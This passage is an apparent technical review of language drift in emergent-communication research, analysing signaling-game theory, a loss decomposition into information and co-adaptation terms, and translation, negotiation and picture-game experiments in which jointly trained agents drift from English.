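- If the listener learns too, it keeps getting practice at "red". With both agents following the slopes of $U$, its reading of "red" passes 0.95 at about $t=0.1$. By then, the speaker has moved only about 0.1% of its messages to "green", and it soon moves them back.

Mutual learning therefore reinforces whatever is already in use. Here it preserves English, which is lost when the listener is frozen. Stöpler and colleagues warned about this weakness of frozen listeners.

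Joint learning doesn't prevent the pair from switching between words that work equally well. Once the listener decodes both "red" and "green" perfectly, the speaker's average gradient no longer favors either. Biologists call this kind of change neutral drift because selection neither helps nor hinders it. In training, it could have at least two causes. REINFORCE updates the speaker after each sampled sentence, so the speaker's mix of words keeps shifting at random unless the baseline matches the reward exactly. Also, a network doesn't store a separate entry for each word, so an update prompted by one sentence can change how the listener interprets others, including ones it never receives.

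A pair doesn't need to start with an unused word. If the speaker uses two synonyms for the same state, the frequency of each can drift until one falls out of use, and the listener's interpretation of that word is then free to change. Lee and colleagues' "punk" would fit this explanation, since nothing in the training data linked the word to children, but it would fit equally well with an early mistake that the listener learned to decode.

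### What evolutionary theory adds

Game theorists have studied the same question in populations of speakers and listeners, mostly with the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how much better it does than the average. If a share $x$ of speakers use English and the rest use the reversed code, and a share $y$ of listeners read English and the rest read it in reverse, then $dx/dt=x(1-x)(2y-1)$. This is Jacob and colleagues' equation for the speaker multiplied by $2x(1-x)$, so the boundary is again $x+y=1$. Results about evolving populations are therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to a pair of learners.

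Much of this work is about which codes are stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population using it would drive out any small group of invaders with a different strategy. It is neutrally stable if invaders can't drive it out but may persist alongside it. According to *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006), the economist Wärneryd proved in 1993 that signaling systems are the only evolutionarily stable strategies, and also the only neutrally stable ones if nobody mixes strategies. The abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography summarizes this as "only meaningful communication is evolutionarily stable". Here, "meaningful" means only that signals carry information, so the reversed code also qualifies.

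These results apply to games with exactly as many signals as states. If there is a spare word, no strategy pair is evolutionarily stable, because listeners that differ only in how they read that word always do equally well. In another 1993 paper listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Blume, Kim and Sobel apply a stability condition to sets of strategies, so a population can move among equivalent strategies within a set and still count as stable. They show that stable outcomes exist and are efficient when the players have a common interest, but an efficient code can use any words.

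Pawlowitsch worked out which strategies are neutrally stable when players can mix. An equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

- There cannot be an idle signal at the same time as a state that the listener never infers.
- Two signals cannot both be shared between the same two states, or more generally, no column of $P$ or $Q$ can have its highest value in more than one row if that value is strictly between 0 and 1.

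English with a spare word meets both conditions. The speaker can convey every state to the listener, so the spare word does no harm and the code is neutrally stable. Pawlowitsch describes neutral stability as a situation with "room for neutral drift".

The condition on idle signals also matters because newcomers can spread by putting an idle signal to use. Suppose there are three states, and the speaker sends signal 1 for the first state and signal 3 for the other two, leaving signal 2 unused. The listener never infers the second state, so the pair gets two of the three states right. If a few newcomers use signal 2 for the second state and interpret it that way, they do as well with the old population as its members do with each other, but they get all three states right among themselves, so they spread.

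In this case the pair gains from using an idle word, so the change isn't neutral, but the gain is the same whichever idle word they use. If a pretrained pair had one word for both boys and girls, and the task required the listener to tell them apart, "punk" would earn as much reward as "boy" once both agents used it to mean a boy. Pretraining would give "boy" a head start, because the listener already partly associates it with boys. This may be the most likely way for the reward itself to push a competent pair out of ordinary English, since it only requires a task that needs distinctions the pair doesn't yet express.

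### When learning gets stuck

Learning does not always end in a signaling system. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, simulated the replicator dynamics from random starting populations. With two equally likely states, the population always reached a signaling system. With three, about 4.7% of starts ended in partial pooling, where the signals identify some states but merge others. The six signaling systems in the three-state game are symmetric, so each should be reached from about 16% of the starts.

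In the typical case, the speakers use signal 1 for both of the first two states and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for the third. The listeners can only guess between the first two states, so the population scores ⅔. A separate signal for the second state would fix this, but none is free while the speakers use both 2 and 3 for the third. If a newcomer tried signal 2 for the second state, the listeners would interpret it as the third.

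The synonyms make escape possible because their shares can drift without changing the reward, and if one dies out, newcomers can use it for the merged state. Huttegger concluded in 2007 that neutral drift can upset partial communication, whereas perfect communication withstands both selection and drift. Adding a small rate of random mutation has a similar effect. In simulations with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, Huttegger and colleagues found that the three-state population always ended up close to a signaling system. The escape can be slow. In a simplified version of the game with a 1% mutation rate, a small departure from the pooling point grew at a rate of about 0.003, so it took over 300 units of time to grow by a factor of $e$.

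Finite populations got stuck more often. With 10,000 speakers and 10,000 listeners and no mutation, 93% of runs reached a signaling system. With 100 of each, only 41% did. A 5% mutation rate raised this to about 80%, but it also limited their average reward to about 0.91.

All these runs began with a random mix of strategies and no language, so they show how a code emerges, whereas a pretrained pair starts with a code that already works. Noise did not dislodge a signaling system, which is more relevant to such a pair. In the two-state game with 1% mutation, the share of speakers using the prevailing code settled at about 98.7%, and the population returned to that point after small disturbances. Noise of this size would therefore not move a large population out of English if every word were in use.

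The results also depend on the states being equally likely. Huttegger and colleagues note that if they aren't, even total pooling can be stable in the two-state game. *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, by Jäger, covers unequal probabilities and signals that differ in cost, much as a longer sentence takes more effort. The stable sets there are those in which the largest possible number of events is communicated reliably, whichever signals are used, but some starting points still lead to worse outcomes.

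Over long enough periods, noise can move a finite population from one good code to another. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) analyzes a finite number of players who usually imitate the most successful and occasionally mutate. When mutation is rare enough, the population uses efficient languages in the long run, but it also shows linguistic drift. If mutation favors no word over another, neither does the long-run distribution, so a population that started in English would eventually be no more likely to use English than any equally good relabeling of it. This result describes the limit of very long runs, and a pair of networks trained for a fixed number of updates may stop well before it applies.

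## What the speaker is rewarded for when the listener keeps up

In the two-button model, slowing the listener reduces the weight of the speaker's bad habits. Rita and colleagues analyzed a loss that also covers the opposite extreme, a listener that learns so quickly that it always reads the speaker's current code as well as anyone could. Their main setting is the reconstruction game. An object $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$, and the speaker sends message $m$ with probability $\pi(m\mid x)$. The listener has no candidates to choose from. It has to give every possible object a probability $\rho(x\mid m)$, and both agents try to minimize

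$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \rho(x\mid m)\big]$$

averaged over objects and messages. The loss is 0 if the listener always gives the true object a probability of 1. It is 0.693 if that probability is ½ and 2.303 if it is 0.1. The unit is the nat, which is what a bit becomes when the logarithm is natural.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about $X$, the object, before any message arrives:

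$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

For $n$ equally likely objects this is $\ln n$, so two objects give 0.693 nats and a million give 13.8.

The conditional entropy $H(X\mid M)$ is the average uncertainty about the object that remains for someone who receives the message and knows the speaker's code perfectly. It measures how ambiguous the code is and equals 0 when each message is used for only one object. The mutual information, $I(X;M)=H(X)-H(X\mid M)$, is how much that person learns about the object from the message, on average.

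The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions $a$ and $b$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_x a(x)\ln\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

The divergence is the extra loss from predicting with $b$ when the true distribution is $a$. It is 0 if $a$ and $b$ are the same and positive otherwise. If a message always means Mike and the listener gives Mike a probability of 0.9, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$.

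### Splitting the loss

For a given speaker, the best possible listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's own habits:

$$\rho^*(x\mid m)=\frac{p(x)\,\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi(m)}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi(m)=\sum_{x'}p(x')\,\pi(m\mid x')$$

The probability that a round has object $x$ and message $m$ is $p(x)\pi(m\mid x)$, which equals $\pi(m)\rho^*(x\mid m)$. The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_m\pi(m)\sum_x\rho^*(x\mid m)\ln\rho(x\mid m)$$

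Now replace $\ln\rho$ with $\ln\rho^*-\ln(\rho^*/\rho)$, which is the same number. The first part gives the conditional entropy and the second gives a KL divergence for each message:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_m\pi(m)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation loss}}$$

The information loss depends only on the speaker's code. Since the game fixes $H(X)$, reducing this loss means raising the mutual information. The co-adaptation loss is the gap between the best reading of the code and the listener's actual reading. The listener can reduce only this second loss, while the speaker's choices affect both losses.

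The identity is older than this use. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) credits the corresponding bound to David Barber and Felix Agakov in 2003. Under that bound, any decoder's average log-probability plus $H(X)$ is at most the mutual information, and the shortfall is the same average KL divergence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves it in a few lines for a different purpose. The algebra is therefore sound, and Rita and colleagues added the interpretation of the two terms as forces on a speaker and a listener.

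The name "co-adaptation loss" is confusing in a discussion of drift because the co-adaptation that causes drift is a process, while the loss is the misfit that this process removes. A pair that has adapted so thoroughly that nobody else can understand it has a co-adaptation loss of 0. The rest of the discussion calls this loss the misfit.

### A worked example

Suppose the object is Mike or Jenny with equal probability, and the speaker has two words, "Mike" and "Jenny". A listener trained on human text assigns a probability of 0.9 to the conventional meaning of each word.

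If the speaker uses the names conventionally, the loss is $-\ln 0.9=0.105$. If it swaps them, the listener gives the true object a probability of 0.1 each time, and the loss is $-\ln 0.1=2.303$. The information loss is 0 for both codes, because each word belongs to exactly one child, so all of the loss comes from misfit.

| Listener's probability for the conventional reading | Loss with conventional names | Loss with swapped names |
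|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (frozen after human text) | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| Retrained fully on the speaker's current code | 0 | 0 |

If the listener stays frozen, swapping the names adds 2.197 nats to the speaker's loss each round throughout training. If the listener retrains until it reads the speaker's code perfectly, the loss under either code falls to 0. When the listener is always at its optimum, the misfit is 0 and the speaker can reduce its loss only by raising the mutual information. Renaming the messages one-to-one changes neither the mutual information nor the expected payoff, so nothing in the speaker's loss favors English.

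The claim that a frozen listener penalizes drift and a fully adapted one does not is an inference from Rita and colleagues' formula. They don't draw this conclusion themselves. Their agents start with random weights and no human language, so the agents have no convention to lose.

Stöpler and colleagues write that a fixed listener anchors communication to its original training data. This anchor consists of the misfit term's penalty on the speaker for departing from the listener's current readings. As in the two-button model, the penalty keeps the speaker using English only while those readings lean toward English.

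A private code can be informative. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), trained agents sent messages that carried far more information about their own state than about the other agent's. Communication improved the task outcome by 0.288 for agents that had trained together, but only by 0.037 and 0.044 when each agent played with a copy of itself, and the last two figures varied a lot between training runs.

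Measures of mutual information therefore can't detect words that have swapped meanings. For example, Brandizzi describes speaker consistency, which measures how closely an agent's messages relate to its later actions. A pair of agents that swapped "attack" and "retreat" throughout would score the same as before.

### Why the speaker might leave English at all

The retrained listener makes both codes equally good, but the speaker also has to get from one to the other. Let $s$ be the probability that the speaker uses the conventional name. Against a listener that always keeps up, the loss is the ambiguity of the code:

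$$H(X\mid M)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

This is 0 at $s=1$ and $s=0$ but rises to 0.693 at $s=0.5$, where the names carry no information. A speaker that starts at $s=0.9$ would have to become less clear before reaching the swapped code, so small gradient steps take it back to English. The two-button model gives the same result if the listener learns much faster than the speaker, because the speaker's starting habits then determine where the pair ends up.

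A spare word removes the hump in information loss. Suppose the speaker sometimes calls Mike "punk" and never uses the word for Jenny. Each of the three words still refers to only one child, so the information loss is 0 however often the speaker uses "punk" for Mike. With a listener that keeps up, the change therefore doesn't increase the speaker's loss. With a frozen listener that reads "punk" as Mike or Jenny with equal probability, the loss would be 0.693 nats for "punk", compared with 0.105 for "Mike".

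The usual training recipe may also push the speaker toward spare words. Rita and colleagues add a small bonus, with a weight of 0.01, for the entropy of the speaker's choice of message. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024), a handbook chapter on such simulations, recommends a term of this kind so that the speaker explores. In the example, splitting Mike's rounds evenly between "Mike" and "punk" would earn a bonus of 0.007. If the listener has learned both words, the split brings no loss to offset that bonus. With the frozen listener, the split lowers the reward by 0.294, so the bonus is too small to matter.

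A listener can't adapt to a word it has never received, so its pretraining determines how it first interprets a new word such as "punk". The listener also stays fixed during each speaker update, because the usual method treats its parameters as constants when computing the speaker's gradient. A listener that keeps up differs from a frozen one after that update, once it has adapted to what the speaker just did.

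### What a frozen listener fails to penalize

The misfit term differs between two messages only if the listener's output differs. If a listener trained on human text gives the same answer to "is cat?" and "is it a cat?", the speaker gets no extra penalty for the shorter message. So a frozen listener should preserve meaning better than grammar.

Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, exploit this gap. They train agents in generations. In each generation they freeze the old sender and receiver, then train a new sender until the frozen receiver reconstructs the same picture from its messages as from the old sender's. Most work of this kind instead teaches the new sender to copy the old sender's messages. If the receiver turns several messages into the same picture, the new sender can use any of them without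 penalty, and a further term rewards it for making its messages as different from one another as possible. Elberg and colleagues want more language drift between generations because it lets them search more widely for codes with a regular structure. A frozen receiver leaves the sender the same freedom when the aim is to prevent drift and keep English.

### Other games and other rewards

Most drift experiments don't use the reconstruction game with a log-probability loss, so it matters whether the split also holds for other games and losses. Rita and colleagues extend the split in three ways.

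If the reward is the listener's expected accuracy, the best listener always picks the most likely object given the message. The information loss is then one minus the best accuracy that the speaker's code allows. This loss is no longer an entropy, but it still reaches its minimum exactly when no two objects share a message, and renaming the messages doesn't change it.

In a game with candidates, such as the picture game, the listener uses the message $M$ and the candidates $Y$ to find the target's position $F$, and the information loss becomes $H(F\mid M,Y)$. The message only has to supply what the listener can't tell from the candidates alone. With two pictures, the listener's uncertainty is 0.693 nats at the start of a round, so no message can reduce the loss by more than that, however much else it conveys.

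The speaker and listener may also optimize different things, as they do in the picture game. This adds a third term, which Rita and colleagues call the alignment bias, for the gap between the best listener for the speaker's reward and the best listener for the listener's own loss. The term vanishes if each message is used for only one object, since both ideal listeners can then identify the object with certainty. It depends only on the speaker's code and those two ideal listeners, so it doesn't favor any particular words.

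Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, used the result to ask which inputs end up sharing a message. They assume a listener that is always the best possible one for its speaker, which removes the misfit. Their answer depends on the game. If the listener has to pick the target from independently drawn candidates, an optimal code can group inputs arbitrarily, and even messages assigned at random can be optimal. If it has to reconstruct the input and loses the squared distance from the truth, the speaker's loss becomes

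$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[X\mid m]$$

which is small only if inputs that share a message are close together. (Statisticians minimize the same quantity in k-means clustering.) Experiments on simple shapes and handwritten digits mostly agreed, although the agents used the available messages differently from what the theory predicts.

The choice of task can therefore determine which things share a word, but not which word they share.

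*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that, under common training procedures, agents convey little more about their inputs than the task requires, so training does not maximize the mutual information. This suggests that a pretrained speaker may actually lose the distinctions a game never tests, as the payoff allows.

A designer who wants the objective to favor some words has to add a term that depends on them. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) proposes replacing the usual objective with the one used to train variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. That objective includes a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for messages that depart from a reference distribution. The goal is to make invented languages more natural in their word lengths and segments. But if the reference were a language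 model trained on human text, the penalty would change when the agents renamed their messages, as a defense against drift requires.

Researchers who study how languages emerge usually avoid reward terms that favor a specific language. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* advises against them and recommends measuring communicative success without any human prior, so that features of language can emerge from the task.

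### Training with different listeners

To see how the misfit affects a language, Rita and colleagues trained speakers and listeners from scratch on artificial objects. Each object had six attributes, each with ten possible values, so there were a million possible objects. The agents trained on only 4,000 of them. Messages were up to ten symbols long, drawn from a vocabulary of ten, so there were far more possible messages than objects.

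Computing the two losses exactly would require summing over all the objects. The researchers instead froze both agents and trained a new "probe" listener on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The probe's remaining loss estimates the information loss, and the real listener's loss beyond that is the misfit.

With ordinary joint training, the information loss quickly fell to about 0 on both the training objects and the full set, which means the speaker had found an unambiguous code. The misfit between speaker and listener also kept falling on the training objects, but it grew on unseen objects. Rita and colleagues call this co-adaptation overfitting.

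They then varied how the listener learned:

- The continuous listener trains alongside the speaker throughout, as in most earlier work.
- The partial listener restarts from random weights after every speaker update and trains for a set number of steps.
- The early-stopping listener also restarts each time, but trains until its performance on a separate set of 1,000 objects stops improving.

To score a finished language, they trained another new listener on the speaker's messages, with early stopping, and measured the fraction of unseen objects' attributes it got right. Random guessing would score about 0.10. They also measured topographic similarity, a correlation that is high when similar objects get similar messages.

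| Listener during training | Score on unseen objects | Topographic similarity | Misfit on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with the best regularization tried | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Partial, best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The regularization in the second row combined weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, with the removal of a normalization layer. Weight decay on the speaker hardly helped (0.62 against 0.58), so Rita and colleagues conclude that the listener is the main source of the overfitting.

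The agents' performance depended heavily on the number of training steps for the partial listener. Below 50 steps, the listener learned too little, and the agents did badly even on the training objects. Between 50 and 250, they did well on both training objects and new ones. Above 250, they were perfect on the training objects, but their performance on new ones collapsed.

In another experiment, the researchers changed how much the misfit counted in the speaker's loss:

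$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}}$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ this is half the ordinary loss. At $\alpha=0$ the speaker learns only from the probe, which closely approximates having a listener that always keeps up on the training objects. The language scored about 15 points higher on unseen objects at $\alpha=0.5$ than at $\alpha=0$. The misfit term therefore helps the language, even though it also overfits.

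These two findings are compatible. A regular code, with one symbol for each attribute, can carry the same information as a list of 4,000 arbitrary labels. But a real listener learns the regular code faster, so the speaker earns more reward for using it while the listener is still learning. This advantage shrinks if the listener trains long enough to memorize the labels, because it then reads an irregular code just as well. A listener that has learned only what generalizes therefore gives the speaker a stronger incentive to be regular than one that fits a small training set perfectly.

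The effect also appeared with photographs, where the listener had to find the target among 1,000 candidates. On celebrity faces, early stopping raised the score from 0.94 to 0.97 with the full training set and from 0.39 to 0.69 with 2,123 faces. On a collection of general photographs, it raised the score from 0.96 to 0.98 with the full training set and from 0.51 to 0.64 with 12,683 images. Topographic similarity did not improve along with these scores, so the evidence that a more regular language improves generalization is limited to the artificial objects.

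Pretrained agents could overfit in the same way. A drift experiment usually trains on a limited set of pictures or sentences, and continuous training could lead a speaker and listener to develop their own meanings that work only on that set. Rita and colleagues' experiments don't test this. A pretrained listener can already interpret far more language than the game uses, which may protect it from overfitting.

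Their remedy, restarting the listener from random weights, also doesn't carry over directly, because it erases everything the listener learned from human text and leaves it to learn only from the speaker's messages. To keep some pressure toward English, a designer would have to restart the listener from its pretrained weights and train it only briefly. More training steps would leave less of the misfit, ranging from a frozen listener at zero steps to a fully adapted one.

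## Experiments that freeze one of the two agents

Once a speaker and a listener have both learned English, an experimenter can continue training both, only the listener, or only the speaker. The cleanest test of co-adaptation would compare training both with training only the speaker, using the same starting parameters for the listener each time. None of the experiments below reports measurements for both runs with the same starting listener, so each provides only partial evidence.

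### A negotiator with a fixed partner

In the bargaining game of Lewis and colleagues, two agents see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and exchange messages until they agree how to divide them. Each agent has its own hidden values for the items, which add up to 10 points. If they record different deals, both score zero. Unlike players in a signaling game, the agents have partly conflicting interests, but they still have to understand each other to close a deal.

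Lewis and colleagues' only evidence on joint training is a remark that updating both agents made their language diverge from human use. They give no sample dialogue or number of runs, so it is unclear how bad the divergence was or whether it happened every time.

Lewis and colleagues measured the perplexity of the agent that trained against a fixed partner. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so a lower value means a closer fit to human text. On human messages from the test set, the imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47, and reward training raised it to 5.86. They point out that some of this rise may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. The training also mixed in supervised updates, so the modest rise doesn't show how much the fixed partner limited drift by itself.

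The agent became specialized to its partner even though the partner was fixed. Against the imitation model it averaged 7.1 points, while a second copy of the imitation model averaged 5.4 in the same role. Against people it averaged 4.3, less than the imitation model's 4.7. The share of dialogues with people that ended in a deal also fell, from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues explain that their reward-seeking agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. This is mostly a change in bargaining style, but the score with one artificial partner was again a poor predictor of success with people.

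### The translation game

Measuring drift is easier in the game of Lee and colleagues, because people have written the English sentence that the speaker should send. The usual measure is BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a human one. It calculates the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human version, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. Each word or run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the human version. The score is the fourth root of the product of the four shares, lowered if the translation is shorter than the human one, and papers usually report it out of 100.

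Suppose the message is "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" and the human English is "a child sitting on a rock formation". Four of the message's eight words match (both uses of "a", one "sitting" and one "on"), as do two of its seven word pairs ("sitting on" and "on a"). No run of three or four words matches, so the message would get a BLEU score of zero on its own. Researchers therefore add up the counts over a whole test set before they compute the score. BLEU also gives no credit for synonyms, so replacing "punk" with "kid" would not raise the score.

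Lee and colleagues pretrained both agents on transcripts of talks, then had them play the game with captions of photographs. Before the game, the speaker's English scored 27.18 and the listener's German scored 16.30. Joint training raised the German score to 24.51 and cut the English score to 12.38. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.48 for the German and 0.67 for the English, so the drop in the English score is far too large to be noise.

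When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and let only the listener learn, the German score reached 22.37. The listener alone could therefore achieve about three-quarters of the gain, by adapting to photograph captions and to the speaker's habits. Letting the speaker learn too raised the German score by about 2 points and lowered the English score by about 15.

The run with a frozen speaker shows how much of the task gain depends on the speaker changing, but it can't show what causes drift, because a frozen speaker can't drift. Lee and colleagues did not include the run that would test this, with a frozen listener and a learning speaker. Their explanation, that a non-linguistic reward causes drift, predicts that the speaker would have drifted in that run too. If co-adaptation were the main cause, the speaker would have kept much more of its English and learned to choose words that the pretrained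 listener already translated well.

The messages became more repetitive. The share of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from 0.87 to 0.65 on the photograph captions, and the speaker used the most common English words less often than people do. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words may help the listener less. This agrees with the payoff analysis, in which the reward preserves only distinctions that affect the score.

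A correct German translation is limited evidence of a private code, because the listener may have guessed what the message left out. In one example, the speaker described an old man in a black jacket as "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The listener's German sentence was about an older man in a black shirt. Lu and colleagues cite this message as a case of "teaching" coming to mean "man", which may be right. But the listener also wrote "shirt", which was neither in the message nor correct, so it was filling gaps with things that captions usually mention and could have guessed the man in the same way. The recurring use of "punk" for "child" is better evidence of a changed meaning.

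### Repeating the joint baseline

Two other groups compared their remedies with plain joint training in the translation game. Lu and colleagues trained without REINFORCE. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, went back to REINFORCE and used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. Both groups averaged over five runs and, in separate comparison runs, froze only the speaker.

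| Experiment | English before | English after joint training | German before | German, speaker frozen | German, both learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 27.18 | 12.38 | 16.30 | 22.37 | 24.51 |
| Lu and colleagues, any message length | 29.39 | 14.5 | 15.68 | 22.02 | 27.11 |
| Lu and colleagues, limited length | 29.39 | 23.41 | 15.68 | 22.02 | 26.94 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 32.6 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 25.1 | 30.3 |

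All three groups found that the speaker lost some English and the German improved, but the loss ranges from 2.6 points to 14.9. (The main text of Lu and colleagues' paper gives their loss as 10.2 points, which disagrees with their own table.)

Message length accounts for much of the loss that Lu and colleagues measured. Their jointly trained speaker tended to end its sentences with strings of full stops. BLEU divides the number of matches by the length of the message, so ten extra full stops after a ten-word sentence would roughly halve the share of matching words. Limiting messages to the length of the French original recovered about 9 of the 14.9 points lost and lowered the German score by less than 0.2 points.

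Two other measures separate the grammar from the meaning. The first is how unlikely the speaker's English is according to a language model trained on ordinary captions. This score rose from 2.49 before joint training to 5.33 after it, and still reached 5.04 with the length limit. For the second, Lu and colleagues had a separate model use the English sentence to pick the right photograph out of 20. It succeeded 21.9% of the time with the pretrained speaker, 9.7% after joint training and 18.9% with the length limit. So with the limit, most of the meaning survived and most of the damage was to the grammar.

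People noticed the damage as well. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English sentences from different speakers. The jointly trained speaker's sentence beat the pretrained speaker's in 25% of comparisons when people could see the French original, and in only 16% when they could not. In a second paper that year, Lu and colleagues again found that the English score collapsed under joint training over five runs, but this is a weak replication because it came from the same group with almost the same setup.

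Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that earlier work overstated the problem. They list some technical differences, including better pretraining and another way of computing BLEU, which means their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. They find the stopping point a more plausible explanation. In the earlier experiments, the German score levelled off while the English score kept getting worse, so further training added drift without improving task performance. They therefore chose learning rates so that the sum of the English and German scores peaked at about 40,000 updates for each method.

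That choice makes drift look smaller, because the sum penalizes a method for losing English. Lee and colleagues stopped at the best German score, and Lu and colleagues reported the English from the point where the German was best, so neither took the English into account. Noukhovitch and colleagues show that a pair can gain most of the available German while losing little English, whereas the earlier papers show how far the English can drift when it doesn't affect the stopping or reporting point. Neutral drift would also make the English keep changing after the task score has stopped rising, but the papers don't test for it.

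Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested whether the listener still understands ordinary English, which the earlier groups had not done. They gave it English sentences written by humans and scored its German translations. Joint training didn't harm this ability, and the jointly trained listener did better than a listener trained with a frozen speaker. They found similar results with larger transformer networks.

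The listener in the two-button model has only one parameter, so it can't learn the reversed code without unlearning English. A real network can learn to read both a garbled sentence and the correct one, because they are different strings of words. In the translation game, the listener therefore seems to adapt mostly by learning to accept more kinds of English. This would let the speaker drift while the listener keeps its original understanding. As a result, the listener in a drifted pair can still understand people even though people struggle to understand the speaker.

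### A small game in which joint training helped

Lu and colleagues also built a simpler game in which they could check every word. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, which makes 3,125 objects. The speaker describes an object in five words from a vocabulary of 25, and the conventional language has one word for each value. After pretraining on 10 objects, the agents got about 65% of words and properties right. They then trained together on 30 objects, and Lu and colleagues tested them on the rest, averaging over four runs.

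Joint training led the speaker to use the conventional word more often and the listener to identify more of the properties. This fits the two-button model's prediction that a pair that mostly follows convention will come to follow it more closely.

But the listener's score rose above the speaker's, so the pair was succeeding with some wrong words. Lu and colleagues followed one property value through training. At first the speaker was most likely to use the correct word for it, but later a neighboring word became more likely. A pair can therefore improve its language on average and still lose individual words, including some the speaker first used correctly. With only 30 training objects, some values would have come up in very few combinations, which may have made their words more likely to drift.

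### Joint and fixed listeners in the picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the run missing from the translation game. They trained speakers with either a joint listener, which learned alongside the speaker, or a fixed listener, which learned from human captions beforehand and then stayed the same. To make the fixed listener's training captions informative, a simple rule picked, for each pair of pictures, the target's caption that shared the fewest words with the other picture's captions.

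People then played the listener on difficult pairs, in which the two pictures were similar. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgments for each speaker. This test is more direct than BLEU because it measures whether a person who knows English can use the message.

A speaker that had never learned English succeeded 98% of the time with its partner but only 50% of the time with people, which is chance. It started from random weights, with 100 symbols and messages ten symbols long, and learned only from the game. This can't count as drift because the speaker had no English to lose, but it is what we would expect from the payoff analysis when nothing ties the pair to human words.

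The other speakers began with a captioning model, which wrote a caption for the target without considering the other picture. People who read its captions chose the right picture 78% of the time, so a speaker that ended below 78% had become less useful to people than when it started. Four of the speakers trained with both kinds of listener:

- The fine-tuned speaker adjusted the captioning model to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original word probabilities.
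- The multi-task speaker trained on human captions and the game reward at the same time.
- The scoring speaker left the captioning model frozen, drew 20 captions from it and learned which one to send.
- The predicting speaker also chose from 20 captions, but it did so by learning to predict which picture a listener would pick after reading each one.

The table gives the success rate with the listener that each speaker trained with, and then with people.

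| Speaker | Joint listener: partner | Joint listener: people | Fixed listener: partner | Fixed listener: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multi-task | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Scoring | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Predicting | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Replacing the joint listener with the fixed one changed human success by +0.06, −0.03, +0.05 and +0.01, or about +0.02 on average. If each success rate is based on 400 judgments, sampling error alone would typically shift the difference between two rates by about 0.03, so neither the individual changes nor their average is clearly distinguishable from zero. The tables also give only one figure per speaker, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

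The design of the speaker made a larger difference. The fine-tuned and multi-task speakers, whose wording the reward could alter, ended below the original 78% with both kinds of listener. The two speakers that could only choose among the captioning model's sentences ended above it. The reward could therefore make a speaker less useful to people even when the listener was fixed and had learned from human captions, which is a reason to look for causes of drift other than co-adaptation.

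The fine-tuned speaker saw only the target while writing, so it could not tailor a caption to the other picture, which may explain part of its result. Without the penalty for changing its word probabilities, its language broke down into strings such as "it is camping camping", and human success fell to 0.62. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this version only with the joint listener, so it is unknown whether the fixed listener would have prevented the breakdown.

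Their measure of pragmatic drift, partner success minus human success, can shrink because the partner is weaker, without any improvement in the language. Averaged over the four speakers, the gap was 0.10 with the joint listener and 0.065 with the fixed one, which seems to favor the fixed listener more strongly. But the largest reduction came from the multi-task speaker, whose gap fell from 0.23 to 0.12 because the fixed listener understood it less often than the joint one had. People also understood this speaker slightly less often.

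The gap also starts below zero. When the speaker sent a randomly chosen human caption of the target, the joint listener succeeded 74% of the time and people 81%, a gap of −0.07. People read English better than that network did. A speaker could develop a few private meanings and still have a negative gap, so a gap near zero doesn't show that a pair has none.

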